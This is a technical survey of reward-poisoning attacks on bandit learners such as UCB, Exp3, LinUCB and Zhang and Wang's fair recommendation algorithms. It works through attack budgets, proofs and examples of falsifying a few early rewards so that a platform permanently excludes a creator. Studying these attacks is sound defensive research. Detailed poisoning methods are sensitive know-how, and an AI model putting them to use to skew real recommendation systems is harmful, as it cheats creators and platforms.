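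Xu and colleagues also found a general condition under which a learner is vulnerable. They call an algorithm *mean-based* if it meets three requirements:

- Its choice probabilities depend only on each arm's recorded average and number of trials.
- A higher recorded average never lowers an arm's chance of selection.
- For an arm that does not have the highest recorded average, more trials with the same average never raise that chance.

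UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling are all mean-based algorithms. Xu and colleagues proved that for any mean-based algorithm whose regret on clean data grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, there is some problem in which an attacker can cause linear regret by tampering with a vanishing share of rounds. In their argument, a learner with low regret must neglect an arm with a long, bad record, because the arm may really be bad. A mean-based learner cannot distinguish a true record from a false one, so it also neglects a good arm whose record has been falsified.

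Any learner that meets the condition is vulnerable, but one that does not meet it may also be vulnerable. The condition does not cover Zhang and Wang's fair algorithms, which use contexts and rule out arms based only on early data, so their attack on these algorithms needed a separate proof.

### Learners with contexts, and learners that expect trouble

*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Rozière and colleagues, 2020) shows that contexts do not protect a learner, even though an arm that is poor for one viewer can be the best for another. In the paper's setting, each arm's true average reward is a linear function of the context and lies between 0 and 1. Whenever the learner chooses an arm other than the target, the attacker replaces the reward with random noise that averages 0, so the other arms look worthless for every viewer. As long as the target's average reward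 is at least slightly above 0 for every viewer, any algorithm with sublinear regret ends up choosing the target almost always, and the total change the attacker makes to the rewards is a vanishing share of T. For LinUCB, the standard extension of UCB to linear rewards, the paper's bound on the number of times the learner chooses another arm is of order (log T)².

The experiments tested two forms of the attack on four algorithms over a million rounds. On data from the film-rating site MovieLens and the joke-rating site Jester, the algorithms chose the target arm more than 94% of the time on average. The attack was least effective against a version of Thompson sampling for linear rewards, which still chose the target more than 77% of the time. Since the target was not the best arm in every context, true regret grew linearly.

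Garcelon and colleagues also locked LinUCB onto target arms by inflating the contexts and leaving the rewards unchanged. The learner records an ordinary reward against an exaggerated context, so it underestimates how much an arm earns per unit of context. On artificial data, the attack raised the share of choices going to the target arms from 29% to 99%. Against linear Thompson sampling, the share rose only from 27% to 31%, though the same attack worked well on the two real datasets. The attacker must predict the learner's choice in advance, which is harder when that choice is partly random.

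Some algorithms don't assume that rewards come from a fixed distribution. The best known is Exp3, which randomises its choices and keeps regret against the best single arm in hindsight to at most about √T for any sequence of rewards fixed beforehand. Xu and colleagues pointed out that Exp3 withstands their attacker, who must commit to a change before the learner draws an arm. However, Ma and Zhou (2023) proved in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* that it does not withstand an attacker who acts after the draw.

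Ma and Zhou work with losses between 0 and 1, where lower is better. If the target arm's loss is always at least ρ below 1, the attacker can leave it unchanged and raise the loss of any other arm to 1 whenever the learner chooses it. The target is then the best arm under the altered losses, and the learner's regret guarantee still applies to those losses. If that regret is of order T^α over T rounds, the learner can choose the other arms only on the order of T^α/ρ times. The oracle attack works the same way, but here the attacker needs to know neither the losses nor the algorithm.

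The attack is harder if the target's own loss may reach 1, because the attacker cannot raise the rivals' losses above that. The attacker therefore also lowers the target's loss, by an amount that shrinks over time. Against Exp3 with the best setting, that amount is t^(−1/4), or about 0.03 after a million rounds. The attacker now has to change the loss in almost every round, and the changes add up to order T^(3/4). Ma and Zhou proved that no attack that works without knowledge of the algorithm can achieve a lower order.

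The table compares these costs. It uses natural logarithms and sets all constants to 1, so the last column shows only how the orders differ.

| Learner | Source | Order of the attack's cost | At 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | Zuo | √(log T) | 4 |
| ε-greedy, exploring at rate 1/t | Jun and colleagues | log T | 14 |
| LinUCB | Garcelon and colleagues | (log T)² | 191 |
| Exp3, target's loss well below 1 | Ma and Zhou | √T | 1,000 |
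| Exp3, any target | Ma and Zhou | T^(3/4) | 31,600 |

An attacker can thus mislead Exp3, but needs more than the polylogarithmic budget that suffices for the first three algorithms. Locking a learner onto an inferior arm does not always cause linear regret. Ma and Zhou give an example in which the target arm is worse by only 1/√T per round, so choosing it in every one of a million rounds loses 1,000 in total.

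### Removing the best arm from a fair learner

Zhang and Wang's destructive attack makes one arm look so bad at the start that the learner rules it out, even for the viewers it would have served best. The attack does not promote a target.

Their algorithm for linear rewards first explores for on the order of log T rounds, choosing each arm with equal probability. It then fits a linear function of the context to each arm's rewards and uses these fits to screen the arms for each later viewer. It keeps the arm with the highest fitted reward and any arm connected to it by a chain in which neighboring arms' fitted rewards differ by at most h/2, and it drops the rest. The number h comes from the assumption that each arm is better than all the others by more than h for at least a share p of contexts.

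By the theorem, a budget of order log T can make this algorithm persistently unfair and give it linear regret. The proof goes as follows.

**Step 1: falsify one arm.** The attacker picks any arm i. Whenever the learner chooses it during exploration, the attacker subtracts

$$A = 2\max_{k}\|f_k\|_\infty + 4$$

where the maximum is the largest size that any arm's true average reaches in any context. At all other times the attacker does nothing.

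The second step is to calculate the attack budget. The attacker uses at most A of the budget in each exploration round. Since A is fixed and exploration lasts on the order of log T rounds, the total budget is of order log T.

Before the attack, arm i could lead another arm by at most twice the maximum. After the attacker subtracts A, arm i trails every other arm by at least 4 in every context.

**Step 4: Accuracy of the fits.** Subtracting the same amount from all of an arm's rewards shifts its fitted function down by exactly that amount. The fit therefore estimates the shifted function as accurately as it would estimate the true one from clean data. With probability at least 1 − 4K/T⁴, where K is the number of arms, every fitted value lies within h/4 of the function it estimates.

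**Step 5: The algorithm applies the screen.** Two errors of at most h/4 each leave the gap of 4 at no less than 4 − h/2. The proof takes h to be less than 1, so the gap stays far above h/2, the threshold for linking two arms. The screen therefore drops arm i for every possible viewer. The algorithm never refits the screen, so it never chooses arm i again.

**Step 6** is to add up the learner's losses. In each later round, with probability at least p, a viewer arrives for whom arm i was better than all the others by more than h, and the learner loses at least h. Its expected regret over the whole run is therefore at least about hpT, which is linear in T.

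**Step 7. Counting the unfair rounds.** For those same viewers, the learner never selects the best arm, but it selects some worse arm with probability at least 1/(K − 1). This gap and the probability p are both fixed, so the learner meets the definition of persistent unfairness. Zhang and Wang also showed that, when T is large, at least pT/4 rounds are unfair with probability at least 1 − (4K + 1)/T⁴.

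They proved a similar result for their second algorithm, which allows each arm's reward to be any sufficiently smooth function of the context. This algorithm divides the contexts into small cells and works in blocks of rounds called *epochs*. In the first epoch, it chooses all arms with equal probability. After each epoch, it permanently drops from each cell the arms that look clearly worse. Subtracting A throughout the first epoch removes arm i from every cell. Here the attacker needs an arm with a clear lead in some context, which the assumptions do not guarantee for every arm.

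The budget for this second attack is polylogarithmic, but the power of the logarithm can be high. The length of the first epoch grows as log T to the power (2β + d)/(β′ − 1), where d is the number of context variables, β measures the smoothness of the reward functions, and β′ describes how quickly an arm's reward drops below the best arm's outside the region where it is best. With d = 2 and β = β′ = 5, the power is 3, and (log T)³ is about 2,600 at a million rounds. With β = β′ = 2, the power is 6 and (log T)⁶ is nearly 7 million, so the budget is small relative to the horizon only over far longer runs.

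### A worked example

Suppose there are two arms, and the context is a single number x, equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Arm 1 earns x on average and arm 2 earns 0. The best policy chooses arm 1 when x is positive and arm 2 when it is negative.

The largest true average is 1, so A = 2 × 1 + 4 = 6. Suppose exploration lasts 500 rounds. The learner chooses arm 1 in about 250 of them, and the attacker uses 250 × 6 = 1,500 of the budget. The fitted function for arm 1 is about x − 6, which lies between −7 and −5, while arm 2's is about 0. The screen drops arm 1 for every x, and the learner chooses arm 2 for the rest of the run.

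For negative x, this is the right choice. For positive x, the learner loses x, so its average loss per round is

$$\int_0^1 x \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\,dx = 0.25$$

The attacked learner loses about 25,000 over 100,000 rounds, or about 0.25 per round. Choosing between the arms by coin toss would lose the same amount on average, so the learner gains nothing from its later data.

Exploration grows with log T, so making the horizon ten times as long extends exploration to about 600 rounds. The attacker then needs a budget only a fifth larger, while the loss and the number of unfair rounds rise tenfold.

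| Horizon | Exploration rounds | Attacker's cost | Reward lost | Unfair rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 600 | 1,800 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 700 | 2,100 | 2,500,000 | 5,000,000 |

An attacker could succeed with a smaller budget. If h = 0.5, the proof requires only a fitted gap of more than 0.25 in every context. When the fits are as accurate as in step 4, subtracting 1.5 per trial is enough, which reduces the total over 250 trials from 1,500 to 375.

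The 500 exploration rounds are illustrative, and the theorem requires far more. Zhang and Wang require exploration to last at least a multiple of log T that depends on the number of arms, the contexts and the noise. In this example, the multiple is at least 19,000 even with very little noise. Exploration would then take about 220,000 rounds, more than twice the horizon of 100,000. With a horizon of a million, it would take at least 269,000 rounds, and an attacker subtracting 6 each time would subtract about 800,000 in total, more than the learner loses. With a horizon of a billion and the same multiple, the attacker would subtract about 1.2 million and the learner would lose about 250 million.

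Such long exploration is used to prove that the unattacked algorithm is fair. The attack needs only reasonably accurate fits, so if an operator explores for a shorter time, as most would, the attack needs a smaller budget. The theorem then no longer applies as stated, but the example's arithmetic still does.

### Why the damage lasts

The attack on the fair algorithm has a lasting effect because the learner never chooses an eliminated arm again, so it collects no genuine rewards that could correct the false ones. The attacker can stop after exploration, and a longer run does not help the learner recover.

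A UCB learner with the common bonus, √(2 log t / N), does eventually return to a neglected arm, but the wait can be very long. Suppose an attacker has left the best arm with N trials, all recorded as 0, and the learner's current favourite averages 0.8. The learner returns to the best arm when its bonus passes 0.8, at about

$$t = e^{0.32N}$$

With 17 false trials, the learner first gives the arm a genuine trial after about 230 rounds. With 50, it takes about 9 million rounds. If the run lasts a million rounds, about 43 false trials are enough to delay the first genuine trial past the end. Most of the damage comes from this delay. If the attacker has gone and the arm really is better, recovery is fast after the first genuine trial, because each good result raises the arm's average and makes another trial more likely.

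If the attacker stays active, occasionally retrying the other arms does not help the learner recover. Under Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB, the learner pulls each non-target arm on the order of log t times in t rounds, and the attacker falsifies those rewards too.

Both kinds of attack therefore depend on log T, but for different reasons. UCB's exploration bonus grows with log t, so the attacker needs a false record long enough to keep the bonus small. Against the linear fair algorithm, the attacker must falsify the whole exploration period, which the operator has set to about log T rounds.

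Timing also matters more for the fair algorithm. Lowering an arm's average by a given amount takes a total change proportional to its number of trials. After 50,000 clean rounds in the example, arm 1 has about 25,000 trials, so lowering its average by 1.5 would take a total change of about 37,500. Even that would not affect the screen, which uses only the exploration data. An attacker who starts late can therefore affect only contexts where the screen has kept both arms, and the difference in reward there is small.

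### What the theorem assumes

Zhang and Wang allow their attacker to know every arm's true reward in every context, but the destructive attack uses little of this knowledge. The attacker looks only at which arm the learner chose, not at the viewer's context. For the linear algorithm, any arm can be the target, because by assumption each is clearly best for some viewer. The attacker does need to know an upper limit on the size of the rewards, to be sure of subtracting enough. They don't need to know when exploration ends, because they can keep the rule in force for the whole run, and it uses none of the budget when the learner doesn't choose the target arm.

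A more serious limitation is that no single change is capped. In the theorem, the attacker subtracts at least 4 from a reward, which is impossible if rewards run from 0 to 1. The attacker can then at most record a 0 every time, and whether that suffices depends on the other arms. Suppose arm 1 earns (1 + x)/2 and arm 2 earns 0.5. If the attacker records every exploration reward of arm 1 as 0, its fitted function is 0 everywhere. Arm 2 appears to lead by 0.5, so the screen still drops arm 1 for every viewer. The attacker lowers rewards by a total of about 125 over 250 trials, and the learner loses 0.125 per round. But suppose arm 2 earned (1 − x)/2 and h were 0.5. Recording zeros would then put arm 1 more than 0.25 behind only when x is below 0.5. For larger x the two arms would count as linked, so arm 1 would survive the screen for the viewers it serves best.

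The earlier attacks have the same weakness. The attack by Garcelon and colleagues requires a target arm that earns some reward in every context. In Xu and colleagues' bounds for UCB, the number of rounds the attacker must falsify scales with the inverse square of the target arm's average reward. In both cases, the arm that the attacker wants to look better must earn more on average than the lowest possible reward.

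A cap can also weaken an attack without stopping it. In the original example with h = 0.5, suppose each change is capped at 1. The fitted function for arm 1 is then about x − 1, and the screen drops the arm only when x is below 0.75. The learner wrongly avoids arm 1 for x between 0 and 0.75. Its average loss per round falls from 0.25 without the cap to about 0.14, so its regret still grows linearly.

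The theorem concerns algorithms that treat all their data as clean. The linear algorithm explores only long enough to average out random noise, and its threshold of h/2 leaves no allowance for deliberate changes to the data. Zhang and Wang proved the attack for their own two unprotected algorithms and, with two arms, for an earlier algorithm for smooth rewards. They did not prove that a polylogarithmic budget can defeat every fair learner. The protected versions they designed explore for longer when the expected budget is larger, and remain fair against any attacker who stays within that budget.

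## How can a small budget skew exposure and leave reward almost unchanged?

The covert attack makes the learner drop an arm only for viewers who like both arms equally, so showing them the other arm adds no regret. The destructive attack reduces the platform's reward because it makes the learner drop an arm even for the viewers who like it best.

### What the theorem states

Zhang and Wang prove that the covert attack works against their smooth-reward algorithm, which screens the arms separately in each small cell of contexts after every epoch. They assume that there are two arms, i and j, that each arm's true average reward is a smooth function of the context, and that the two arms are equally good across a region of contexts with positive volume. The density of contexts never falls below a fixed positive level, so a fixed share of viewers comes from that region.

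Under these conditions, and the regularity assumptions behind the algorithm's own guarantees, an attacker with a polylogarithmic budget can make the algorithm persistently unfair once the horizon T is large enough. The number of unfair rounds is at least a fixed share of T with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{K(5 + 2M^2) + 1}{T}$$

where K = 2 is the number of arms and M is the number of coefficients in the polynomials that the algorithm fits. With two context variables and smoothness β = 5, M is 15, so the chance of failure over a million rounds is at most 911 in a million, or about 0.1%. The bound on the algorithm's regret keeps the same order as without an attack.

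Zhang and Wang note that, with two arms, the theorem also holds for an algorithm from *Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2019) that is designed to minimize regret and has no fairness rule.

Ties for the best arm are of little concern when only regret is studied. Perchet and Rigollet (2011), in *The multi-armed bandit problem with covariates*, assume for simplicity that a problem without contexts has a single best arm, and remark that several best arms would only improve their regret bound. Any of the tied arms is a correct choice, so a tie makes the learner's task easier. But under a fairness rule, an attacker can also exploit the tie.

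### How the learner comes to drop the arm

Zhang and Wang draw four balls inside the tied region, each strictly inside the next. They serve different purposes:

- **D″**, the smallest, contains the viewers for whom arm i is sure to disappear.
- **D′** is where the attacker lowers arm i's rewards by the full amount, a.
- **D** is where the reduction fades smoothly from a to zero.
- **E**, the largest, adds a rim of untouched data around D.

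The reduction therefore forms a dip with a flat bottom and sloping sides. If ψ(x) is its depth in context x, the attacker's change in round t is

$$c_t = \begin{cases} -\psi(x_t) & \text{in the first epoch, if the learner chose arm } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attacker leaves arm j alone, ignores viewers outside D, and makes no changes after the first epoch. Each change is at most a, so the total is at most a times the length of the first epoch. That length is a power of log T, so the budget is polylogarithmic. The actual total is lower because the learner chooses arm i in only half of these rounds and only some of the viewers come from D.

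The dip has sloping sides because the algorithm estimates an arm's reward in a given context by fitting a polynomial to that arm's results from nearby contexts, which works well only if the underlying function is smooth. A sudden drop at the edge of D′ would spoil the fit there. With a smooth dip, arm i's false reward function, f_i − ψ, is as easy to estimate as a true one. With high probability, the estimates for both arms on D′ are within a fixed multiple of ε₁ of the functions that generated the data, where ε₁ is the algorithm's error tolerance for the first epoch.

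The arms actually tie on D′, so arm i now appears to trail by a, plus or minus estimation error. With two arms, the algorithm drops the one that trails by more than 2ε₁. Since ε₁ shrinks as the horizon T grows and a stays fixed, the apparent gap exceeds this threshold when T is large enough.

The algorithm makes this comparison at one representative point per cell. The cells shrink as T grows, so when T is large enough, every cell that touches D″ has its representative point inside D′. The algorithm then permanently drops arm i from those cells.

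From then on, a viewer from D″ sees arm j with probability 1 and arm i with probability 0. Because the two arms have equal merit, this is the largest possible fairness violation. If a share p_D of viewers comes from D″, each round after the first epoch is unfair with probability at least p_D/2, which satisfies the definition of persistent unfairness. Zhang and Wang also show that at least p_D·T/4 rounds are unfair, with the probability given above.

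The attacker needs to find any one ball inside the tied region, not map the whole region. A smaller ball is less likely to include viewers who prefer one of the arms, but it also produces fewer unfair rounds.

### Why the regret keeps its order

Viewers from E add no regret, however the algorithm treats them. The rest of the proof shows that the algorithm serves everyone else about as well as it would without the attack.

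False data could mislead it outside E. To estimate an arm's reward in a context, the algorithm uses results within a radius of

$$H = N^{-1/(2\beta + d)}$$

where N is the number of times it chose the arm in that epoch and d is the number of context variables. Once H is less than half the distance between D and the edge of E, no estimate for a viewer outside E draws on a falsified result. In later epochs there are no false results anywhere, since the algorithm starts each epoch's estimates afresh.

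After the first epoch, the algorithm gets no new results for arm i from D″, and a polynomial fitted near the edge of this gap could be badly wrong. The rim between D and E keeps the gap out of every neighbourhood that matters. Zhang and Wang also choose E small enough that many viewers who like arm i at least as much as arm j remain outside it, so the algorithm still collects plenty of results for arm i overall.

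The usual regret analysis then applies outside E. In each epoch, the algorithm can choose a worse arm only where the gap between the arms is small compared with the previous epoch's error tolerance, and only a small share of viewers have gaps that are small but not zero. Adding up the losses gives the same bound as for the algorithm without an attack:

$$R_T = \tilde{O}\left(T^{\frac{\beta + d - \alpha\beta}{2\beta + d}}\right)$$

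A larger α means rarer near-ties. With β = 2, d = 2 and α = 1, the bound is of order T^(1/3), or 100 at a million rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem preserves this upper bound, but actual regret could still rise by a constant factor or a power of log T.

The condition that T be "large enough" is demanding because the radius H shrinks very slowly. Suppose each context variable runs from 0 to 1 and the rim is 0.1 wide, so that H must fall below 0.05. With β = 2 and d = 2, that takes 64 million trials of an arm in the first epoch alone. With β = 5, it takes about 4 quadrillion. On a real platform, a rim that thin would not stop the false data from affecting estimates for viewers who are not indifferent. The attack is much more practical if the indifferent viewers form a group whose contexts are far from everyone else's.

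### A worked example

Suppose a platform chooses between two creators, A and B, for 100,000 rounds. Two variables between 0 and 1 describe each viewer. The first variable is below 0.1 for one-fifth of viewers, who finish half of the videos from either creator. It is above 0.7 for everyone else, and half of these viewers clearly prefer A and the other half B. In the first epoch, which lasts 2,000 rounds, the learner picks each creator with equal probability.

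The attacker wants to lower A's recorded finish rate among the indifferent viewers by 0.3:

1. About 400 of the first 2,000 viewers are indifferent, and the learner shows A's videos to about 200 of them.
2. About 100 of these 200 viewers finish the video.
3. The attacker changes 60 of the finished views to unfinished ones, so A's recorded finish rate in the group falls from 50% to 20%.

The changes to the rewards total 60, or 200 × 0.3. The attacker has falsified 3% of the records in the first epoch and 0.06% of the records in the whole run. Every falsified reward is an ordinary 0, whereas in the proof of the destructive attack, the attacker subtracts at least 4 from each reward. Small changes can be enough for the covert attack because they only have to create a gap that the learner can detect. If a group rarely finished either creator's videos, the attacker would have less room to lower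 the recorded rates, which cannot fall below zero.

With β = β′ = 5, the learner's threshold 2ε₁ is about 0.16 at this horizon. B's recorded finish rate in the group is about 50%, so A trails by about 0.3. If the learner averaged the results within the group, random variation would bring the gap below the threshold only about once in a thousand runs. The false data also doesn't enter the estimates for the other viewers, because the two groups are at least 0.6 apart and the radius H is about 0.56 after 1,000 trials of each creator.

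The table shows the expected number of views in the remaining 98,000 rounds, excluding mistakes the learner would make even without an attack.

| Viewers | Rounds | A's views without the attack | A's views after the attack | Reward lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A | 39,200 | 39,200 | 39,200 | 0 |
| Prefer B | 39,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indifferent | 19,600 | 9,800 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 98,000 | 49,000 | 39,200 | 0 |

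Creator A loses 9,800 views, a fifth of what A would otherwise have had, and B gains the same number. The platform's expected number of finished videos does not change.

In a longer run, the attack takes more views from A per unit of budget. With these values of β, β′ and d, the length of the first epoch grows as (log T)³, so in a run of a million rounds it would last about 3,460 rounds instead of 2,000. That would raise the budget needed from 60 to about 104, while A's loss would rise from 9,800 views to about 99,700.

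The 2,000-round epoch, like the exploration period in the destructive example, is much shorter than the theorem requires. For this example, Zhang and Wang's formula gives a first epoch of more than 200,000 rounds, twice the horizon, even with one of its small constants set to 1. With a horizon of 10 million rounds, the formula gives a first epoch of about 560,000 rounds. The attacker would then use a budget of about 17,000, and A would lose about 940,000 views.

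### When can two arms tie for a whole group?

Two different arms with linear rewards cannot tie throughout a region of continuous contexts. The difference between their rewards is also linear, so it can be zero throughout a region only if it is zero everywhere, which would make the arms identical. Zhang and Wang rule out identical arms in their linear model by assuming that each arm is clearly the best for some viewers. If creator A earns 0.3 + 0.4x and creator B earns 0.5, for example, they tie only at x = 0.5. With more context variables, the ties lie on a line, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, which has no volume, so a viewer drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing on it.

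The linear learner fits one function to all of an arm's results, so it also lacks the local estimates that confine the damage in the smooth case. If the attacker lowers an arm's rewards by 0.3 for a fifth of viewers, the fitted function falls by an average of 0.06 across all viewers, including those with a preference.

A yes-or-no variable could let an attacker target one group of viewers, although Zhang and Wang's linear model does not allow such variables. Let x be 0 for a new viewer and 1 for a returning one, and suppose the creators earn 0.3 + 0.2x and 0.3 + 0.1x. They tie for every new viewer. The linear fit can match new and returning viewers separately, so an attacker could lower one creator's results among new viewers without affecting the estimate for returning ones.

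The assumptions are more restrictive than v1 suggests when it describes partly overlapping regions as natural for smooth rewards. Two smooth functions can be equal throughout a region and separate beyond it, but they must separate very gradually. At a distance r from the edge, the gap can be at most of order r^β. To keep its estimates reliable, however, the fair algorithm needs an arm to fall behind at a minimum rate outside the region where it is best, with a gap of at least order r^(β/β′), where β′ is greater than 1. No pair of functions can meet both requirements close to the edge. For example, with β = 4 and β′ = 2, smoothness allows a gap of at most about r⁴, while the algorithm needs at least about r². At r = 0.1, these are 0.0001 and 0.01 if the constants are 1.

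The minimum rate does not apply to an arm that trails the best one by at most T^(−β/(2β+d)) everywhere, a threshold that equals 0.01 at a million rounds when β = d = 2. The assumptions therefore seem to allow tied regions only if the indifferent viewers form a separate group, as in the example, or if the arms are almost identical for everyone.

If the tied region had an ordinary edge, the attacker could still cause persistent unfairness, because the algorithm drops arm i on the basis of the first epoch, when it still chooses both arms equally often everywhere. That part of the proof does not depend on the minimum rate. But the proofs that regret keeps its order and that the algorithm is fair when nobody attacks it would no longer apply.

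### Can exposure move to a worse arm?

In the proof for the covert attack, the favoured arm is exactly as good as the excluded one, although Zhang and Wang describe the attack in v1 as tricking the algorithm into "favoring inferior items". An attacker can shift only a limited amount of exposure to a strictly worse arm without changing the order of the regret.

The limit comes from the *margin condition*, an assumption about how many viewers have a small but real preference. Rigollet and Zeevi (2010), in *Nonparametric Bandits with Covariates*, state it for two arms as

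$$P\left(0 < |f_1(X) - f_2(X)| \le \delta\right) \le C_\delta\, \delta^{\alpha}$$

for every small δ, where C_δ is a constant. The left side is the share of viewers for whom the gap is at most δ but not zero. Exact ties do not count, so the condition puts no limit on them. In a test case in *Batched Single-Index Global Multi-Armed Bandits with Covariates* (2025), for instance, all arms are equal except within small bumps, and the condition still holds because the tied regions contribute nothing to this probability.

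A rough calculation, which is not in Zhang and Wang's paper, shows how much unfairness near-ties allow. If the attacker makes the learner choose the worse arm for every viewer whose gap is between 0 and δ, and all constants are 1, the attack affects at most T·δ^α rounds. Each of these rounds loses at most δ, so the added regret is at most T·δ^(1+α).

If α = 1, suppose the attacker can hide 100 units of regret over a million rounds. The regret bound is of this order when β = d = 2. Setting 1,000,000 × δ² = 100 gives δ = 0.01, so the attacker can make about 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 rounds unfair, or 1% of the total.

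One of Rigollet and Zeevi's examples fits these numbers. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and the arms give rewards of x − 1 and 0, then exactly 1% of viewers have a gap of at most 0.01. Their average gap is 0.005, so the true loss would be about 50.

No other choice of viewers would help the attacker much. Every wrong choice outside this 1% loses more than 0.01, so 100 units of regret pay for fewer than 10,000 of them, and the total cannot exceed about 20,000. Rigollet and Zeevi proved the general version of this limit. For any policy with regret R, the expected number of times it chooses a strictly worse arm is at most of order

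$$T^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha}} R^{\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}}$$

They call this number the inferior sampling rate. Goldenshluger and Zeevi (2009) had already studied it alongside regret in *Woodroofe's one-armed bandit problem revisited*. The limit on wrong choices also limits unfair rounds. With two arms, the worse arm has a more than 50% chance of being chosen in any round that is unfair to the better arm, so the number of such rounds is at most twice the expected number of wrong choices.

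The limit, as a share of all rounds, is (R/T)^(α/(1+α)), which shrinks towards zero whenever regret R grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. With β = d = 2 and α = 1, it falls from 1% at a million rounds to 0.1% at a billion. In the example with indifferent viewers, the unfair share stays at about 20% however many rounds are played. Under the margin condition, an attacker can therefore keep a fixed share of rounds unfair without raising the order of regret only if there are exact ties for a fixed share of viewers.

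The same reasoning confirms that such an attack cannot succeed against distinct linear arms. Their margin condition has α = 1, and the linear algorithm's regret is of order (log T)², or about 191 at a million rounds. This limits the number of unfair rounds to about 13,800, and the limit grows only as √T·log T.

Unfairness can be greater when near-ties are common. The table again uses a million rounds, 100 units of regret, and constants of 1.

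| α | How the gap grows with distance r from the point where the arms cross | Largest gap misused, δ | Unfair rounds | Share of all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.5 | r² | 0.002 | 46,000 | 5% |
| 0.2 | r⁵ | 0.0005 | 215,000 | 22% |

In the last row, the arms differ so little over such a wide range of contexts that the attacker does almost as well as if they were exactly tied. The shares in all three rows still shrink as the horizon grows, though slowly at α = 0.2.

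Linear regret can also be small over a limited run if the loss per round is small. In the worked example, the fifth of viewers who were indifferent might instead finish A's videos 50.1% of the time and B's 50%. If the attacker gets A excluded from that group, the platform loses 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 finished videos per round. Over the remaining 98,000 rounds of a 100,000-round run, that is about 20 finished videos out of tens of thousands. The regret is still linear, so the attack is not covert by the formal definition. Over a billion rounds, the loss would reach 200,000 finished videos.

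This case satisfies the margin condition only with a large constant. A fifth of viewers have a gap of at most 0.001, so with α = 1 the constant must be at least 200. An attack therefore needs exact ties to stay covert at every horizon, but over a limited run a consistently tiny gap helps the attacker nearly as much.

### Is it unfair if no better option lost out?

One could object that a covert attack on tied arms harms nobody who matters to the platform, because viewers like the videos they receive just as much, the operator collects the same reward, and no creator loses a place to a worse one.

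The objection considers only the viewers and the operator. Zhang and Wang argue that a creator who gets much less exposure than an equally good rival over a long period can suffer for it, even if the platform's regret stays small. Exposure brings in income, and creator A in the example loses a fifth of it, although viewers are indifferent between A and B.

Lost income cannot be the whole answer, because the fairness rule also lets a slightly better creator take every view, and the rival then loses just as much. The rule allows that loss because the rival's videos are slightly worse, whereas A's loss after a covert attack comes only from 60 false records.

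If a platform gave all the views to one creator by a fair coin toss, the other would get nothing, but both would have the same chance of winning before the toss. Ordinary Thompson sampling does something similar when a lucky start decides the split. An attacker, however, decides in advance who will lose, and if the attacker is a competing seller, they gain the loser's share. Zhang and Wang's rule is stricter than the coin toss, since it requires equal chances in every round.

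The claim that the platform loses nothing also depends on the set of arms staying the same. Zhang and Wang warn that creators who are denied deserved exposure may lose trust in a platform or leave it, and that content may become less varied. If A left, the two fifths of viewers who strictly prefer A would have only B, and the platform would lose reward from them. The regret formula would not include that loss, because A would no longer be among the available arms.

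## Does the covert attack depend on the definition of fairness or the kind of learner?

The covert attack matters only if excluding one of two equally good arms is unfair under the chosen definition of fairness. The learner must also keep excluding that arm after the attacker stops, which depends on how it collects and uses its data.

The earlier example with creators A and B can be used to compare other rules and learners. Early in a run of 100,000 rounds, recording 60 finished views as unfinished lowers A's finish rate among indifferent viewers from 50% to 20% over 200 views. Zhang and Wang's algorithm then drops A for that group, and A loses 9,800 of the group's remaining 19,600 views.

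### Exposure that follows merit more closely

*Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* requires each arm's chance of selection to be proportional to its merit:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{m(\mu_a)}{\sum_{a'} m(\mu_{a'})}$$

Here μ_a is the arm's true average reward, and m is a function, chosen by the operator, that turns this average into a positive merit score. The paper measures unfairness by *fairness regret*, which adds up the distance between the correct and actual chances over all arms and rounds:

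$$FR_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a |\pi^*(a) - \pi_t(a)|$$

Tied arms must have equal chances, so excluding A breaks the rule. Each view in the indifferent group then adds ½ for A and ½ for B to the fairness regret, which totals 19,600.

A learner that follows this rule would not drop A. Suppose the operator sets m(μ) = 0.1 + μ. With recorded finish rates of 20% and 50%, A's chance falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or one in three. A therefore keeps collecting genuine results, which dilute the 60 false ones. If the learner acts on its recorded averages and chance variation is ignored, A loses only about 230 views over the rest of the run, and would lose about 115 more in a run ten times as long. To hold A's average at 20%, the attacker would have to keep lowering new rewards, by a further total of about 2,000 that grows in proportion to the length of the run.

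However, the choice of m matters a great deal. With m(μ) = e^{20μ}, small differences in reward become large differences in merit, and A's chance drops to about 0.25%. By the same rough calculation, A then gets only about 240 of the 19,600 views, which is nearly as bad as exclusion. The paper's bound on fairness regret grows with the steepness of m and shrinks as the lowest possible merit rises. The paper also proves that, even without an attacker, the steepness must be limited and the lowest merit kept away from zero. If the lowest merit may be as small as 1/√T, there is a merit function for which every algorithm has expected fairness regret of at least 0.015T on some problem.

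Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, proposed a rule based on the whole distribution of rewards. A policy is *calibrated* if it chooses each arm with the probability that this arm would give the highest reward in that round:

$$\pi_t(a) = P\left(a = \arg\max_j r_j\right)$$

with ties broken at random. In their example, one arm always pays 1, while the other pays 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.8, so a rule based on averages lets it have every round. Calibration requires a split of 60 to 40. If the second arm paid 2.5 instead of 2, the averages would be equal but the calibrated split would still be 60 to 40, which uniform merit-based fairness forbids.

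For creators A and B, whose rewards are both 1 or 0 with equal probability, calibration requires an even split, so exclusion is again a violation. Liu and colleagues' learner first draws a plausible average for each arm, as Thompson sampling does, then simulates one reward per arm and picks the highest. With 1-or-0 rewards, A's chance of being picked is ½ + (p_A − p_B)/2, where p_A and p_B are the estimated finish rates. The attack lowers this chance to about 35%, and A loses about 250 views before the genuine results dilute the false ones. The rule would protect A less if B's finish rate were close to 100%, because A would almost never win the simulated comparison once the attacker pushed A's recorded rate close to zero.

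### Guaranteed minimum shares

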